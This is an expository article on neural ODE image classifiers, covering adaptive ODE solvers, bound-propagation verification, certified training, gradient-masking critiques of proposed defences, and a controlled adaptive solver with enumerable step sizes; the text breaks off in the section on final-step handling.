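# Certified training and robustness verification of neural ODE image classifiers

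## Neural ODE classifiers and what it means to certify one

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a part of a neural network whose output is the solution of a differential equation. Such an equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes at every moment, and together with a starting value it fixes the whole later course of that quantity. In a neural ODE the quantity is a vector of hidden activations z(t), and a smaller neural network g supplies the rate:

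dz/dt = g(z, t), with t running from 0 to T.

The output is z(T), which equals z(0) plus the integral of g along the path. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) proposed this construction as a replacement for a stack of layers. These equations rarely have a closed-form solution, so a numerical ODE solver approximates z(T) in steps, evaluating g at several points along the way.

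In an image classifier, the ODE block sits between an encoder and an output layer. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, built a small classifier of this kind for MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. Two convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), reduce the image to 32 channels of 4 by 4 values. These 512 numbers are z(0). The ODE block then runs from t = 0 to t = 1, and its g consists of two more convolutions with ReLUs, each of which receives t as an extra channel. Because g ends in a ReLU, its output is never negative, so each of the 512 numbers can only grow or stay the same. Average pooling reduces each channel to one number, and a linear layer turns the 32 results into ten scores, called logits, one per digit.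 The digit with the highest logit is the prediction.

Certifying a neural ODE classifier on an image means proving that its prediction stays correct for every small change to that image. How hard this is depends heavily on the solver.

### One Euler step is a residual block

Euler's method is the simplest solver. It treats the rate of change as constant over a short step of size h:

z(t + h) ≈ z(t) + h·g(z(t), t).

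A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input, mapping z to z + f(z). An Euler step has the same form, with f = h·g. Four Euler steps of size 1/4 are therefore a residual network of four blocks that share the same weights and differ only in the value of t they receive.

The earliest residual networks do not match Euler steps exactly. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights* (Avelin and Nyström, 2019) points out that the original block applies one more ReLU after the addition, and that the formula becomes an Euler step only without it. The inventors of the ResNet dropped this ReLU in their follow-up paper. Avelin and Nyström scaled g by 1/N in each of N layers and compared training this network with training the neural ODE. The expected weights and the expected loss differ by at most a constant divided by N. Their proof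 requires a penalty on large weights and a cap on the weights that enter the loss. In their experiments, the speed of convergence varied considerably with the problem and could be much faster than the bound.

Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters. Chen and colleagues replaced the six residual blocks in a small MNIST residual network with one ODE block. The new network had a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the original.

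Better solvers than Euler's method evaluate g several times per step and combine the results in a weighted sum. The Dormand–Prince method, which Zeqiri and colleagues use, needs six evaluations per step. If the step size is fixed in advance, the whole computation still consists of copies of g joined by additions and multiplications with known constants. It therefore unrolls into an ordinary feed-forward network of known depth, which a verifier written for residual networks can process. The computation this takes grows with the number of steps.

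### How an adaptive solver sets its steps

A fixed step wastes effort where the path of z is nearly straight and loses accuracy where it bends. Adaptive solvers adjust the step as they go, by a mechanism that Pal, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Opening the Blackbox*, lay out for neural ODEs. From one set of evaluations of g the solver forms two different weighted sums, and so two estimates of z(t + h). The estimates have different orders, where the order of a method says how fast its error shrinks as the step shrinks. The distance between the two serves as an estimate of the error made in this step. Zeqiri and colleagues write the normalised version as

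δ = ‖ẑ₁ − ẑ₂‖₁ / τ,

where ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the two estimates, the double bars sum the absolute differences over all coordinates, and τ is the error that the user tolerates. If δ is at most 1, the solver accepts the step and time advances to t + h. If δ exceeds 1, it discards the result and tries again from the same t with a smaller step. In both cases the next step size is h·δ^(−1/p), where p is the order of the solver. The exponent comes from the assumption that δ grows like h to the power p, so that the new step should bring δ close to 1. With p = 5, an estimate of δ = 32 halves the step and an estimate of δ = 1/32 doubles it.

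*On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2022) describes the refinements used in working software. The tolerance combines an absolute part, such as 10⁻⁶, with a part relative to the size of the state, such as 10⁻³. A safety factor of about 0.9 makes the new step slightly smaller than the formula gives, and typical limits stop the step from growing more than tenfold or shrinking to less than a fifth of its size in one update. Between those limits, the new step size still varies continuously with δ.

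A one-dimensional example shows how this can lead to different computations for nearby inputs. Let g(z) = z, and let the two estimates come from Euler's method and Heun's method, which averages the slopes at the start of the step and at Euler's end point. Euler gives z + hz and Heun gives z + hz + h²z/2, so they differ by h²z/2. With h = 0.2 and τ = 0.02, the first error estimate is δ = z(0). An input of 0.81 passes the test, and since p = 2 here, the next step is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222. An input of 1.21 fails, and the solver starts over with a step of 0.2/1.1, or about 0.182.

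Trained networks behave the same way, and *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) explains why. For a method of order m, the error in a step grows roughly in proportion to the mth Taylor coefficient of the solution. That coefficient describes how the solution's path bends, and the path depends on the input. Chen and colleagues considered this an advantage because the solver can adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of the problem. The amount of computation also depends on training. Pal and colleagues needed about 253 evaluations of g to classify MNIST digits at a very tight tolerance, and 177 after adding the solver's error estimates to the training loss as a penalty.

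Zeqiri and colleagues tested whether small changes to an image could change the solver's steps. They altered images to push the error estimates of the first two steps across the nearest threshold, regardless of the effect on the predicted digit. When every pixel could move by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack changed the steps for 98.9% of 1,000 test images on normally trained classifiers. They used a controlled adaptive solver, which can only double, halve or keep its step size, so the attack had to switch it between these coarse options. A proof that follows only the steps taken for the original image would therefore miss computations that the solver performs on nearby images.

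### Robustness and three kinds of accuracy

Write f(x)ⱼ for the logit of class j on image x, and let t now stand for the correct class. The classifier is robust at x with perturbation radius ε if

arg maxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = t for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The norm, written with double bars, determines which changes count as small. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The same radius allows different changes under each norm. On MNIST, an L-infinity radius of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once, which gives an L2 length of 2.8. An L2 radius of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 to one pixel, or of about 0.0036 to all of them. Zeqiri and colleagues use the L-infinity norm and keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

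Standard accuracy is the percentage of test images a classifier gets right without any perturbation. Adversarial accuracy is the percentage it still gets right under a particular attack, and certified accuracy is the percentage it is proven to classify correctly throughout the perturbation region. The true robust accuracy, which is the percentage it classifies correctly under every perturbation in that region, lies between the certified and adversarial accuracies.

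The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the allowed region and repeatedly shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classification loss. After each shift, it moves the image back to the nearest point of the region. The attack succeeds if the predicted class changes.

PGD can fail to find a counterexample that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of an eight, which a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts within a radius of 0.1. Exhaustive search over the same region found a version that the network classified as a two. High adversarial accuracy may therefore only mean that the attack was too weak.

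A low certified accuracy is also ambiguous. Zeqiri and colleagues trained neural ODEs for MNIST on images produced by PGD. At a radius of 0.1, the networks' adversarial accuracy was 95.4%, but their certified accuracy was 0.0%. Either the networks have weaknesses that the attack missed, or they are mostly robust and the verification method is too crude to prove it.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *TorchLean*, a framework for checking neural network proofs by computer, that a property can hold for the object a verifier analyses while the deployed system runs a different one. Rounding is one of their examples, since most proofs assume exact real arithmetic, which computers do not use. Neural ODEs add another gap, because the prediction comes from the solver's approximation, and a proof about the exact solution z(T) does not cover that approximation without a further argument.

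### Bounding a network over a whole region

Exact verification is possible for ReLU networks because each ReLU is either on or off, so a program can work through the combinations. This is slow because there are so many of them. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a simpler method when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Most work on larger networks relies on bound propagation, which computes a range that is certain to contain every value a neuron can take but may be wider than necessary. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, the classification is proven robust.

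Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. If the intervals entering a linear layer Wz + b have centres μ and half-widths r, the outgoing intervals have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new bounds. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

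Linear bound propagation keeps more information. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the neurons in the previous layer, then substitutes backwards layer by layer until only input pixels remain. To compute an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper function if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower function if the coefficient is negative. Finally, it sets each pixel to the worse of its two extreme values. DeepPoly and CROWN are two such methods. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, designed CROWN to cover activation functions beyond the ReLU.

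Linear layers fit this scheme exactly, and so do many ReLUs. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0 the output is always zero, and if l ≥ 0 the output is always z. The trouble comes from an unstable ReLU, one with l < 0 < u, whose graph has a kink inside the interval. Here one encloses the graph between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two end points of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope λ from 0 to 1. Zeqiri and colleagues take λ = 1 when u ≥ −l and λ = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines. A variant called α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent instead. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) describes this variant for use in electricity grids. Smooth activations such as tanh need a similar pair of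 lines for each neuron, and *Certified but Private* (2026) gives a procedure for finding them.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ both be 0, with an L-infinity radius of 1, so that each ranges over [−1, 1]. The logits are

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3.5) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and class 1 is correct. To certify the input one must show that the margin y₁ − y₂ stays above zero.

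With intervals, x₁ − x₂ + 3.5 lies in [1.5, 5.5], so y₁ does too. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2], so y₂ lies in [0, 2]. The smallest margin these ranges allow is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the proof fails.

With linear bounds, the first ReLU is always on and y₁ equals x₁ − x₂ + 3.5 exactly. The second is unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so its upper line is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. Subtracting gives

y₁ − y₂ ≥ (x₁ − x₂ + 3.5) − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 2.5.

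The worst case is x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where the right-hand side is 0.5. The margin is positive, so the input is certified.

The interval calculation went wrong because it let x₁ take two values at once. For y₁ to reach 1.5, x₁ must be −1, and for y₂ to reach 2, x₁ must be 1. The linear calculation keeps x₁ as a variable, so part of its effect on y₁ cancels against its effect on y₂. The linear calculation is not exact either, since the true smallest margin is 1.5. The whole difference arises because at the corner x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, the second ReLU receives 0 and outputs 0, while the upper line gives 1.

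Interval arithmetic gives especially loose bounds for residual steps. For example, when g(z) = −z, which shrinks everything towards zero, an Euler step of 0.5 maps z in [−1, 1] to 0.5z, in [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic treats z and −0.5z as unrelated and adds their ranges, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After four steps, the interval bound has grown to about ±5.1, while the true range has shrunk to about ±0.06. Linear bounds are exact in this example because z − 0.5z is simplified to 0.5z before the range of z is substituted.

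The gap can be just as large on real networks. George and colleagues ran several methods on 30 verification problems for fully connected MNIST networks. Intervals proved none of them, CROWN proved six, and a stronger α-CROWN program reached 13, though their proof checker had not replayed its output. Linear bounds can still be looser than intervals at individual neurons. With λ = 1, the lower line of an unstable ReLU drops to l, which is negative, while the interval method gives zero. Zeqiri and colleagues therefore compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

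### Training on an upper bound of the loss

Few networks turn out to be certifiable by accident. Certified training builds the bounds into the loss. The starting point is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which for logits y and correct class t is

L(y, t) = ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)), summed over the wrong classes i.

Ideally, training would minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss anywhere in the allowed region, but finding that largest loss is generally intractable. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst point PGD finds, which can only underestimate the maximum, while certified training uses an upper bound. The loss rises whenever a difference yᵢ − yₜ rises, so inserting an upper bound for each difference gives an upper bound on the loss. Gowal and colleagues do this with worst-case logits, taking the lower bound for the correct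 class and the upper bound for every other class.

In the two-input network above, the loss is 0.03 at the unperturbed input and 0.20 in the true worst case. Linear bounds give an upper bound of 0.47 on the worst-case loss, and interval bounds give 0.97. Training to minimize either bound pushes the true worst-case loss down and also moves the weights towards values for which the bound is tighter.

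That second effect explains why the crude method does so well in training. Gowal and colleagues trained on interval bounds and checked the results with an exact solver. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, they cut the share of test images without a certificate from 19.32%, the best earlier result, to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share fell from 78.22% to 67.96% at a radius of 8/255. The methods they beat used tighter bounds that took more computation. They mixed the worst-case loss with the ordinary one, gradually reducing the ordinary loss's weight from all of the total to half, and raised ε slowly from zero. Without the slow increase, training did not work properly.

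### An input region meets an adaptive solver

All of these methods assume a fixed list of layers, each with known weights. A neural ODE has such a list when its solver uses fixed steps, but not when the solver is adaptive, as the earlier one-dimensional example shows.

Now suppose the input ranges over the interval from 0.81 to 1.21. The first error estimate δ equals the input, so the test δ ≤ 1 splits the interval in two. Inputs up to 1 move on to time 0.2, with next step sizes that fill the range from 0.2 to 0.222. Inputs above 1 stay at time 0 and retry with step sizes between 0.182 and 0.2. Those retries succeed, which spreads these inputs over the same range of times. Within two attempts, a single interval of inputs has produced infinitely many solver trajectories, which are sequences of times and step sizes.

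A verifier that works layer by layer cannot handle this, because the factor h in the residual step z + h·g(z, t) is now a function of the input rather than a constant. So are the time t and the number of steps, which is the depth of the network. Enclosing h and t in intervals would require multiplying one uncertain quantity by another at every step, following both outcomes whenever δ might fall on either side of 1, and combining inputs that have reached different times. Zeqiri and colleagues judge such an analysis intractable. They note that the first attempts to verify neural ODEs avoided the problem by leaving the solver out and bounding only the learned dynamics, in very few dimensions.

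## Neural ODEs that resisted attacks without a proof

The first claims that neural ODE classifiers are robust rested on attacks that failed. Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, compared them with residual networks and called them "natively more robust". Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, made a broader comparison. They built pairs of classifiers with about the same number of parameters, one with an ODE block and one with an ordinary residual block, and trained both on clean images and noisy copies. They attacked only images that the network classified correctly. On MNIST, under PGD with a radius of 0.2, the neural ODE kept 64.7% accuracy and the ordinary network 32.9%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the accuracies at a radius of 5/255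 were 27.2% and 14.0%. On ten classes of larger photographs the advantage almost disappeared, with accuracies of 12.3% and 11.2%.

### Trajectories that cannot cross

Yan and colleagues explained the advantage with a classical theorem. If g is continuous in t and Lipschitz in z, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in z, then two solutions with different starting points never meet. In one dimension, a perturbed input that starts between two others must therefore end between them, so the distance between the outer two at time T limits how far the output can move. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) supports a similar conclusion with an upper bound on the change that adversarial noise can cause in a numerical Runge–Kutta solution.

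But in one dimension, the theorem guarantees only the order of the trajectories and doesn't limit the distance between them. Under dz/dt = 10z, trajectories that start at −0.01 and 0.01 reach about −220 and 220 at time 1 without crossing. In two or more dimensions, the theorem doesn't guarantee even the order, because a trajectory can pass around its neighbours. This applies to the small MNIST classifier described earlier, which has 512 dimensions.

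What does limit the distance is Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues also cite:

‖z̃(T) − z(T)‖ ≤ e^(LT) · ‖z̃(0) − z(0)‖,

where z̃ is the trajectory of the perturbed image. They considered L too hard to control directly and proposed TisODE, the time-invariant steady neural ODE, instead. It removes t from the inputs of g. A solution that starts further along an existing path then simply runs ahead on that path: if the perturbed start is z(T′), the perturbed output is z(T + T′). The output error is therefore the distance that the original state would still travel after time T, and TisODE penalises that travel with the extra loss term

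Σᵢ ‖ ∫ |g(zᵢ(t))| dt ‖, with t running from T to 2T and i over the training images.

This covers only perturbations that lie on the image's own path, a single curve in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) objected in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* that if g is zero everywhere, the penalty is zero too, but the ODE block passes every perturbation on unchanged. The measured gains were small. On MNIST, TisODE raised accuracy under PGD from 64.7% to 67.4% at a radius of 0.2, and from 13.0% to 13.2% at 0.3.

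### A stable network that other attacks broke

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, began as defenders. They designed an ODE block with two coupled states,

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz) and dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx),

where σ is a strictly increasing activation function and γ a small positive damping. Without σ and γ, this flow only rotates the combined state, so a perturbation keeps its length. For the full block they stated a stability theorem: for any output change one is willing to accept, some input radius exists that keeps the output within it at all times. The theorem gives no value for that radius. It also requires positive damping, while the experiments set γ to zero.

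They tested two networks on CIFAR-10. SONet uses these blocks throughout a ten-layer residual network, and SOBlock replaces only the first convolution. Both were trained only on clean images. The comparison network was an ordinary ten-layer ResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on an image and on its attacked version. All attacks in the table use an L-infinity radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

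| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Under PGD, SOBlock seemed more robust than adversarial training, with higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but this did not hold up under the two attacks in the last columns. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) replaces the cross-entropy with a loss on the gap between logits. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients and instead estimates a direction by evaluating the loss at randomly shifted images. An attack with full access to the gradients should normally beat one without, as it does for the TRADES network. For SOBlock, the gradient-free attack is stronger, which is a typical symptom of gradient masking, where the gradients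 mislead the attacker but adversarial images still exist.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the adaptive solver was responsible for the resistance to attacks. With a larger base network, SOBlock's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 0% with Euler's method or a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a fixed step of 1. With the adaptive Dormand–Prince solver, it was 71.20% at a tolerance of 0.1 and 63.87% at 0.001. A plain neural ODE without the stabilising design scored 0% with either fixed-step solver and 42.69% with the adaptive one at a tolerance of 0.1.

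This comparison does not isolate the effect of the solver, because each network was trained with its own solver and so has different weights. The fixed-step networks also took a single step, while the adaptive ones took two or more. The collapse under CW and SPSA is a firmer result because only the attack changes.

### How an adaptive solver misleads a gradient

At every PGD iteration, the software runs the solver on the current image and differentiates the resulting computation. The solver sets the step sizes during this run. If the software treats them as constants, the gradient describes a network with exactly those steps. When PGD then changes the image, the error estimates change and the solver uses different steps. The new loss therefore comes from a slightly different network and may not increase as the gradient predicted.

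Even a gradient that accounts for changes in step size misses the effect of the accept-or-reject test. In the earlier example, g(z) = z, the test splits the inputs at 1. With a safety factor of 0.9 added and integration stopped at T = 0.2, the solver multiplies an input just below 1 by 1.2 in a single Euler step of 0.2. Just above 1, it rejects that step, retries with a step of 0.18 and then covers the remaining 0.02, which multiplies the input by 1.18 × 1.02 = 1.2036. The output therefore jumps by 0.0036 at 1, but the slope on either side does not reflect the jump. SPSA compares outputs at separate images, so it can detect such jumps and any changes in step size.

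PGD amplifies errors in the gradient because it keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Where the true gradient is close to zero, a small error can move the pixel the wrong way. Huang and colleagues measured the solver's first step during a 1,000-iteration attack on a plain neural ODE. It shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 at a tolerance of 0.1, and from 0.097 to 0.094 at a tolerance of 0.001. The larger change at the looser tolerance is consistent with their finding that accuracy under PGD was higher when the tolerance was looser.

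The adaptive solver probably explains only part of PGD's failure. CW also differentiates through the solver, and it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so the gradients were still good enough for an attack with a better loss. Some of PGD's failure must come from the cross-entropy, which flattens out when a network is very confident. Adaptive steps also cannot explain the results of Yan and colleagues, who used Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1. When trained only on clean images, their neural ODE correctly classified 73.2% of heavily noisy MNIST digits, compared with 56.4% for the ordinary network. Gradient masking cannot produce that difference because random noise uses no gradients, but random noise is also almost never the worst-case perturbation.

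### The solver's tolerance as a defence

If the solver affects the attack, a defender might use that effect on purpose. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) found that accuracy under attack on MNIST varied even among fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods that differ only in their coefficients. In *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization* (2021), Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues studied the solver's tolerance. They trained at a tolerance of 10⁻³ and attacked with the L2 version of CW, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

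In one experiment the attacker knew the tolerance and used the same value. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on every image at every tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 1. The changes it needed were about six times as large on average at the loosest setting as at the tightest, while the error on clean images rose from 9.1% to 11.3%. On MNIST the success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.7%. A successful image still existed for each remaining digit, because this attack puts no limit on the size of the change and any digit can be redrawn as another. The attack stopped after a fixed number of iterations without finding one, so its failures don't show that those digits were safe.

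The proposed defence draws several solver tolerances at random between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ for each image, and rejects the image if too few of the resulting predictions agree. Carrara and colleagues chose random tolerances because an attacker can easily match a fixed change. They tested the defence against an attacker who knows the network but not the defence. Randomness does not stop an attacker who knows the defence either. Such an attacker can use a standard technique, expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws to look for an image that fools the network at most tolerances. The follow-up paper, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (2022), considers attackers who change the tolerance themselves.

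### SODEF and its re-examination

Kang and colleagues designed their method, SODEF, so that the dynamics would remove the perturbation. It relies on equilibrium points, which are states that stay fixed because g is zero there. If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of g) have negative real parts at such a point, nearby states flow back to it. A small perturbation to an image whose features start close to a stable equilibrium would then barely change the output, provided T is large enough.

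Computing eigenvalues during training is expensive, so SODEF uses a sufficient condition on the entries J_ij of the Jacobian. Averaged over the features z(0), the training should achieve

- ‖g(z(0))‖ close to zero,
- J_ii < 0 for every i,
- |J_ii| > Σ |J_ij|, summed over j ≠ i, for every i.

If each diagonal entry of a matrix is negative and larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. SODEF turns these conditions into penalties and adds a fixed output layer that keeps the classes far apart. Kang and colleagues also proved that when the features fill a continuous region, no continuous g can make almost all of them stable equilibria, so the conditions hold on average at best.

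SODEF's results against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, looked strong. On CIFAR-100, SODEF had 79.10% accuracy under attack at an L2 radius of 0.5, while TisODE had 4.06%. On CIFAR-10, adding a SODEF block after a fixed TRADES network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

The same experiment also gave reason for caution. Square, the only attack in the set that uses no gradients, reduced the combined network's accuracy to 62.21%, while the gradient-based attack on the cross-entropy reduced it to 70.90%. Without SODEF, the gradient-based attack had been the stronger of the two. Kang and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, which computes adversarial images on one network and feeds them to another. PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet cut SODEF's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 55.59% to 34%, and they named gradient masking as a possible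 reason. Even so, 34% was far above the 3.80% that TisODE kept under direct PGD.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, repeated the test on the TRADES version. They noticed that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. It fails often against a robust network, so a transfer test built from its output consists mostly of clean images. They instead ran a stronger form of PGD with three losses on the TRADES network alone, kept the resulting images even when the attack failed, and tested SODEF on them. SODEF's accuracy on 1,000 images was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the TRADES network without the ODE block. The gap is too small to prove that SODEF reduces robustness, but the reported improvement did not appear in this test.

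### Controlling how fast trajectories separate

More recent methods try to control the growth of a perturbation itself. Eigenvalues are a poor guide to that over a finite time. The linear system with Jacobian rows (−1, 100) and (0, −1) has only the eigenvalue −1, yet by time 1 it has multiplied some perturbations by about 37. A better measure is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. If this number, the logarithmic norm, is at most m along both trajectories and everywhere on the straight lines between them, then

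‖z̃(T) − z(T)‖₂ ≤ e^(mT) · ‖z̃(0) − z(0)‖₂.

Unlike the Lipschitz constant in Grönwall's inequality, m can be negative. The defenders' best argument is that the flow is then contractive, meaning it provably shrinks every perturbation in that region. Regularisation can promote contractivity by adding a penalty to the loss where the flow expands. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) seeks stability through the smallest possible change to the weights. Zubov-Net, from *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025), draws on Zubov's extension of Lyapunov's theory, which describes the whole set of states that flow to a given equilibrium.

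Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, penalise the growth rate along each training trajectory. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent of an input x is

λ(T, x) = (1/T) · ln ‖∂z(T)/∂x‖₂,

so an infinitely small perturbation grows by at most a factor of e^(λT). They trained classifiers on the two-moons dataset, two interleaved crescents of points in the plane. A penalty over the whole time span of 10 shortened the trajectories but hardly changed the decision boundary, because the output layer simply scaled its weights up again. In one of their two models, a penalty on the first 2 time units widened the zone of low confidence between the classes and kept the accuracy. Kuehn and Wöhrer take this as a gain in robustness, but they ran no attack, certified nothing and left images to future work.

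### From a separation bound to a certificate

A bound on separation becomes a certificate for one image when it covers the whole path from pixels to logits. Suppose the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor K, the flow obeys the bound with rate m, and the solver's result lies within η of the exact solution for every image in the region. Let wⱼ be the output weights of class j. The prediction is then certain to stay at the correct class t if, for every wrong class j,

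f(x)ₜ − f(x)ⱼ > ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖₂ · (K·e^(mT)·ε + 2η),

with ε measured in the L2 norm. The output weights have to appear here because of the rescaling that Kuehn and Wöhrer observed.

Whether the condition can hold depends mostly on the exponent. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 on MNIST is equivalent to an L2 radius of ε = 2.8. With this ε, K = 1, T = 1, ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖₂ = 1 and an exact solver, the condition would require a logit gap of about 416 if a Lipschitz constant of 5 replaced m, but only 1.03 for a contractive flow with m = −1.

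The difficulty is proving m for every state that a perturbed image can reach. A training penalty lowers m at the training points but leaves the states between them unchecked. SODEF's condition on the rows would make the flow contractive in the L-infinity norm if it held throughout such a region. But its loss adds up all rows and averages over images, so it can be low even when a few rows violate the condition. FI-ODE, a later method based on Lyapunov functions, does check its condition over a whole region of states. An adaptive solver's tolerance cannot serve as η, because it limits an estimate of the error in each step rather than the true error at time T.

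## A solver whose step sizes can be enumerated

An ordinary adaptive solver can produce infinitely many trajectories, so Zeqiri and colleagues restricted how the solver changes its step size. Their controlled adaptive solver (CAS) still adjusts its step size based on the estimated error, but it can only multiply it by a fixed whole number α, divide it by α or keep it. This restriction works for any adaptive solver. Their experiments applied it to the Dormand–Prince method (dopri5), with α = 2 and an error tolerance of τ = 0.005.

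### The update rule and its threshold

After attempting a step of size h from time t, the CAS computes the normalised error estimate δ in the same way as an ordinary adaptive solver. It then sets the next step size to

- α·h if δ ≤ α^(−p),
- h if α^(−p) < δ ≤ 1,
- h/α if δ > 1,

where p is the order of the solver. As before, the solver accepts the step if δ ≤ 1 and otherwise repeats it from t with the smaller size.

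The threshold α^(−p) follows from the way the error estimate depends on h. The solver compares a method of order p with one of order p − 1, both starting from the same state. As *Runge-Kutta Methods* (2011) sets out, a method of order q makes an error of roughly β·h^(q+1) in one step, where β does not depend on h. The two errors here are therefore proportional to h^(p+1) and h^p. For small h the h^p term dominates their difference, so

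δ ≈ C·h^p

for some constant C. A step of size αh would give an estimate of C·(αh)^p = α^p·δ, which is at most 1 exactly when δ ≤ α^(−p). The CAS thus enlarges a step only when it expects the larger step to pass the test. For dopri5, p = 5, so with α = 2 the threshold is 1/32, or about 0.031. With α = 4 it would be 1/1024, and the solver would keep small steps until the error was a thousand times below the tolerance.

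By the same formula, if a step fails with δ between 1 and 32, halving the step size should bring δ to between 1/32 and 1. The repeated step should then pass, but not by enough to trigger a doubling, so the solver does not keep switching between two sizes.

These predictions hold for small steps. Ranocha and Giesselmann (2023), in *Stability of step size control based on a posteriori error estimates*, note that solvers of this kind must also work when numerical stability rather than accuracy limits the step. A wrong prediction makes the CAS reject a step or take a needlessly small one, but it does not invalidate a certificate, because the verifier analyses whatever steps the rule produces.

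### From a continuum to a list

In the earlier one-dimensional example, g(z) = z, inputs from 0.81 to 1.21 produced infinitely many trajectories within two attempts, whereas a CAS with α = 2 produces three. Here p = 2, so the threshold is 1/4. On the first attempt, with h = 0.2, inputs up to 1 pass and keep their step size, while inputs above 1 restart from time 0 with h = 0.1. On the second attempt, inputs up to about 0.833 reach time 0.4. Those between 0.833 and 1 fail at time 0.2 and halve their step, and those above 1 reach time 0.1.

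In general, a CAS with α = 2 that starts at time 0 with step size h can reach three (time, step size) pairs after one attempt. Each of these leads to three more:

| After one attempt | Then the step doubles | Then it stays the same | Then it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h, 2h) | (3h, 4h) | (3h, 2h) | (h, h) |
| (h, h) | (2h, 2h) | (2h, h) | (h, h/2) |
| (0, h/2) | (h/2, h) | (h/2, h/2) | (0, h/4) |

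The nine pairs after two attempts are all different, but one of them, (h, h), was also reachable after a single attempt. Such repeats are common because α is a whole number, so every larger step is a multiple of every smaller one and the solver's times fall on a shared grid.

Zeqiri and colleagues made the same comparison for ordinary dopri5, assuming that δ is always between 1/64 and 4. After one attempt, the next step size can be anything from about 0.76h to 2.3h. After two attempts, the reachable pairs of time and step size fill whole areas of the plane.

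### The first step, the last step and failure

If the next step would pass the final time T, the solver clips it to T − t, so every trajectory ends exactly at T. For example, with T = 1 and h = 0.4, the solver clips a step from t = 0.8 to 0.2. If a clipped step fails, halving it produces step sizes outside the usual grid, but the solver allows only two rejections after clipping.

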